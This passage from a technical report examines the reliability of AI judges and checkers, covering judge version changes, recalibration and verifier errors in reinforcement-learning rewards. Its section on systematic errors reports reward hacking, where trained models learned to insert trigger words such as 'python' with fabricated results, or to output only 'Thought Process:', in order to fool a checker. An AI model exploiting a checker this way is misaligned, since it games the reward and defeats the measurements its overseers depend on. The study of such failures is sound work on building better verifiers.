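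Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a two-stage review, which kept the decision model's confident verdicts and passed the other cases to a language model. This saved money but added little accuracy. Even with thresholds chosen using the right answers, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points. The second judge mostly made the same mistakes as the first. On Jev's most confident errors, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with about 50% expected if their errors were independent.

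Another option, used in some proof pipelines, is to follow a broad critic with a strict filter that dismisses complaints it cannot confirm. In the example's strict setting, a filter that overturns 70% of false rejections and 5% of correct ones would lower F from 60% to 18% and H from 95% to about 90%. The cost would fall from 620 to 268.5 when 5% of items are flawed, and from 640 to 357 when 10% are. But the filter has to be good at recognising real flaws. If it overturned more than about 20% of correct rejections when 10% of items are flawed, the cost would be higher than without the filter.

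The gain was smaller when Farrag filtered code reviewers' rejections by running each proposed fix. This removed about a third of the false rejections but let through slightly more buggy programs. If accepting a buggy program is 20 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, the filter is worth using when 5% of programs are buggy, but not when half are.

A lenient second stage can accept wrong answers that a strict first stage rejected. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based checker of mathematics answers that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, and a language model that rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. If the language model reconsidered everything the checker rejected, the share of correct answers rejected could fall to about 1.7%, assuming independent errors. But the language model would also reconsider every wrong answer and accept about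 a third of them.

A small trained model called TinyV reconsiders only the answers that a rule rejects. According to Gupta and Joshi, using it to supply training rewards raised the trained models' accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time per step. TinyV's false acceptance rate is unreported, so the gain may have come with some risk of accepting wrong answers.

### When the judge changes version

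A pipeline that switches to a newer model often keeps its old prompt and cut-off. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) tested whether this is safe by having old and new versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals from Ho and colleagues' collection. They measured the gap between sound and flawed proposals on a smaller test set. The table gives shifts and gaps in standard deviations of the scores.

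| Change of judge | Average shift | Gap between sound and flawed | Share of top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 1.88 → 3.17 | 37% |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter | 1.00 → 3.92 | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.73 → 0.24 | 59% |

Newer judges were therefore not reliably stricter, and Gemma's small shift could be due to chance. Some of the turnover in the top 30% is also noise, since a judge that scores the same proposals twice picks somewhat different ones each time. Beyond that, the version change added 12 percentage points of turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

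Recalibration means fitting a rule that converts scores from the old scale to the new one. It works when all the scores have moved in much the same way. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, scores fell by 0.73 standard deviations and 33% of proposals crossed the cut-off. A conversion fitted to 48 test proposals reduced that share to 19%. For Qwen, a conversion fitted to at least 40 proposals typically corrected more than three quarters of the average shift, but it explained less than 8% of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed.

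Recalibrating scores cannot restore the old ranking when a new version of the reviewer ranks proposals differently. The new Gemma was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so no single adjustment for strictness could make their scores match. Every conversion Zhang and Yang tried predicted the new scores less well than the unconverted old scores did. An operator would do better to rescore the old proposals with the new version, since it was much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones.

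Recalibration also can't help when the scores barely vary. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, so almost any cut-off would accept or reject nearly all of them. The model still wrote specific comments on each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it listed more for flawed proposals than for sound ones. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation. The same model version could tell good work from bad on code reviews, so a judge that passes a check on one task needs another check before it is used on a different one.

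Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 model calls before a new judge replaces the old one. The operator first checks whether more than half the scores have the same value, or whether sound and flawed items get nearly the same scores. In either case, the new judge should not be used. If the old and new versions' rankings differ more than two rankings from the same version, the operator should rescore or keep the old judge. If the ranking is stable but more than 10% of items cross the cut-off, recalibration is enough.

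These limits are provisional, because Zhang and Yang set them after seeing some of their data. A small test set can also mislead in either direction. The small set overstated Gemma's shift (0.30 instead of 0.11) and understated the share of proposals that crossed the cut-off for GPT-5.5 (12.5%, compared with 33% in the larger pool). An operator who has decided how much each kind of error matters should also measure H and F again, because agreement with the old judge does not show that either judge is right.

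A change of prompt calls for the same check, because Laubrock concluded that the criterion depends on the model and prompt together. A change in input format, such as adding the restaurant's name to each review that Chen and colleagues' overseers read, also calls for it.

### Errors in a training reward

A reviewer's errors can have larger effects when another model learns from its verdicts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model writes several answers to each problem, an automatic checker accepts or rejects each one, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the accepted ones.

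Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compared the two errors by adding random mistakes to a checker of Python programs. A small model that started at 12.8% accuracy reached 20.8% with the original checker. It reached 16.0% when the checker rejected 70% of correct programs, and 14.6% when the checker accepted 70% of wrong ones. Both faulty checkers had a Youden's J of 0.3, but false acceptances did somewhat more damage than equally frequent false rejections.

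Their simplified theory offers an explanation. It makes the strength of the training signal proportional to

J / √(a(1 − a))

where *a* is the share of answers the checker accepts. At the model's starting accuracy, the checker with false rejections accepts about 4% of answers, all of them correct. The checker with false acceptances accepts about 74%, and only about a sixth of those are correct. The formula gives signals of 1.6 and 0.7, so the first checker teaches more than twice as fast. By the same formula, the advantage reverses once the model gets most answers right. At 90% accuracy, the signals are about 0.7 with false rejections and 1.8 with false acceptances. Which random error is worse may therefore depend on how difficult the problems are for the model.

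Random errors may do little harm if they are infrequent. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversed the test results for all of a model's answers to randomly chosen programming problems. Reversing up to 20% of the results lowered the average final score by less than one point, although the estimate is uncertain and the true loss could be larger. They also tested unequal error rates, but caution that those results can't show whether precision generally matters more than recall.

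*When Are Finite-Sample Certificates Non-Vacuous for Verifier-Guided RLVR?* (2026) likewise reports little difference in accuracy between the two kinds of error once training corrects for them. Accuracy was 71.8% when most of the checker's errors were false acceptances and 72.0% when most were false rejections. Learning only from the more trustworthy verdicts raised both figures by about two points but required discarding more than half of all verdicts.

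Systematic errors are more dangerous, because a model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write imitation Python code followed by a made-up result. Gupta and Joshi give the final accuracy as 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. A checker that accepted any answer containing "Certainly" did less damage, with accuracy levelling off at 64.3%, because a model can add that word and still do the arithmetic.

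The false acceptance rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. Few answers may contain the trigger at first, but every one that does earns a reward, so the trigger becomes more common. When Egashira and colleagues instead made the checker reject correct answers in a common format, the models stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with a correct checker.

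The same thing happens with ordinary AI judges. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which phrases that usually introduce reasoning could fool the judge, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:". But false acceptances do this kind of harm only if the model can find and repeat what causes them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that passed some wrong programs, and the share of rewards going to wrong programs stayed roughly flat during training. Repairing the tests for 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of those rewards.

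False rejections also do harm. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, correcting a checker's false rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. Still, the evidence favours a training checker that leans towards rejection, at least where a model could learn to exploit false acceptances. OpenAI also chose over-sensitive checkers for training. The evidence is narrow, however, since 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

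Rewards can't be used alone to tell whether a model is exploiting its checker, because they rise both when it learns to answer correctly and when it learns to trigger false acceptances. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the information available in ordinary training is generally not enough to detect wrong answers that the checker accepts. It proposes auditing the correctness of some answers and using the results to correct the training.

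Another approach is to trust only the rejections. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studies checkers whose rejections are nearly always right but whose acceptances are less reliable. Public tests caught 82% to 91% of faulty programs, while a language model checking its own answers to Olympiad problems caught 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. The paper treats an accepted answer as not yet disproved.

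### Rejecting by default and being ignored

"Reject unless shown safe" is a sensible rule when a false acceptance could be disastrous, but only if the reviewer can recognise safe work. In the worked example with 5% of items flawed, the strict setting accepts 380 sound items and 2.5 flawed ones. If a false acceptance is more than 152 times as bad as a false rejection, rejecting everything unread does less harm than using the reviewer at all. With 10% of items flawed, that threshold falls to 72 times. For the most serious risks, an operator therefore needs stronger evidence, such as tests or a more sensitive reviewer, which a stricter prompt cannot provide.

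The main argument against strict defaults is that people stop listening to the reviewer. This concern led Trębacz and colleagues to give up some recall in the Codex reviewer. Chen and colleagues add that an overseer that rejects too much sends correct work back to the people it was supposed to relieve.

In the worked example, when 10% of items are flawed, the strict setting rejects 635 items, and about 85% of those rejections (540) are wrong. Users would soon notice this, and if they overrode about 21% of its rejections at random but still obeyed the lenient setting, the strict setting would lose its advantage. They might not keep trusting the lenient setting either, because 78% of its rejections are wrong.

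The argument that people would ignore a noisy reviewer is stronger than the evidence for it. Trębacz and colleagues report that more than 80% of reactions to the Codex reviewer's comments were positive. Even when Codex had written the code, 46% of the comments led the author to change it. These figures show that people use a fairly precise reviewer, but OpenAI did not report a comparison with a noisier one.

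The risk that a reviewer will be ignored also depends on who receives its rejections. A model searching for a proof cannot switch off its grader, and after a false rejection it usually only has to try again. Developers can ignore comments, so a strict critic needs a filter that removes unconfirmed complaints before developers see them. If a rejection blocks a release, the operator can reduce the harm from false rejections by letting the author appeal to a person. The operator can also record how often people overturn the reviewer. That record would supply checked labels for the next measurement of F, but the operator would still need to sample accepted work to measure H.
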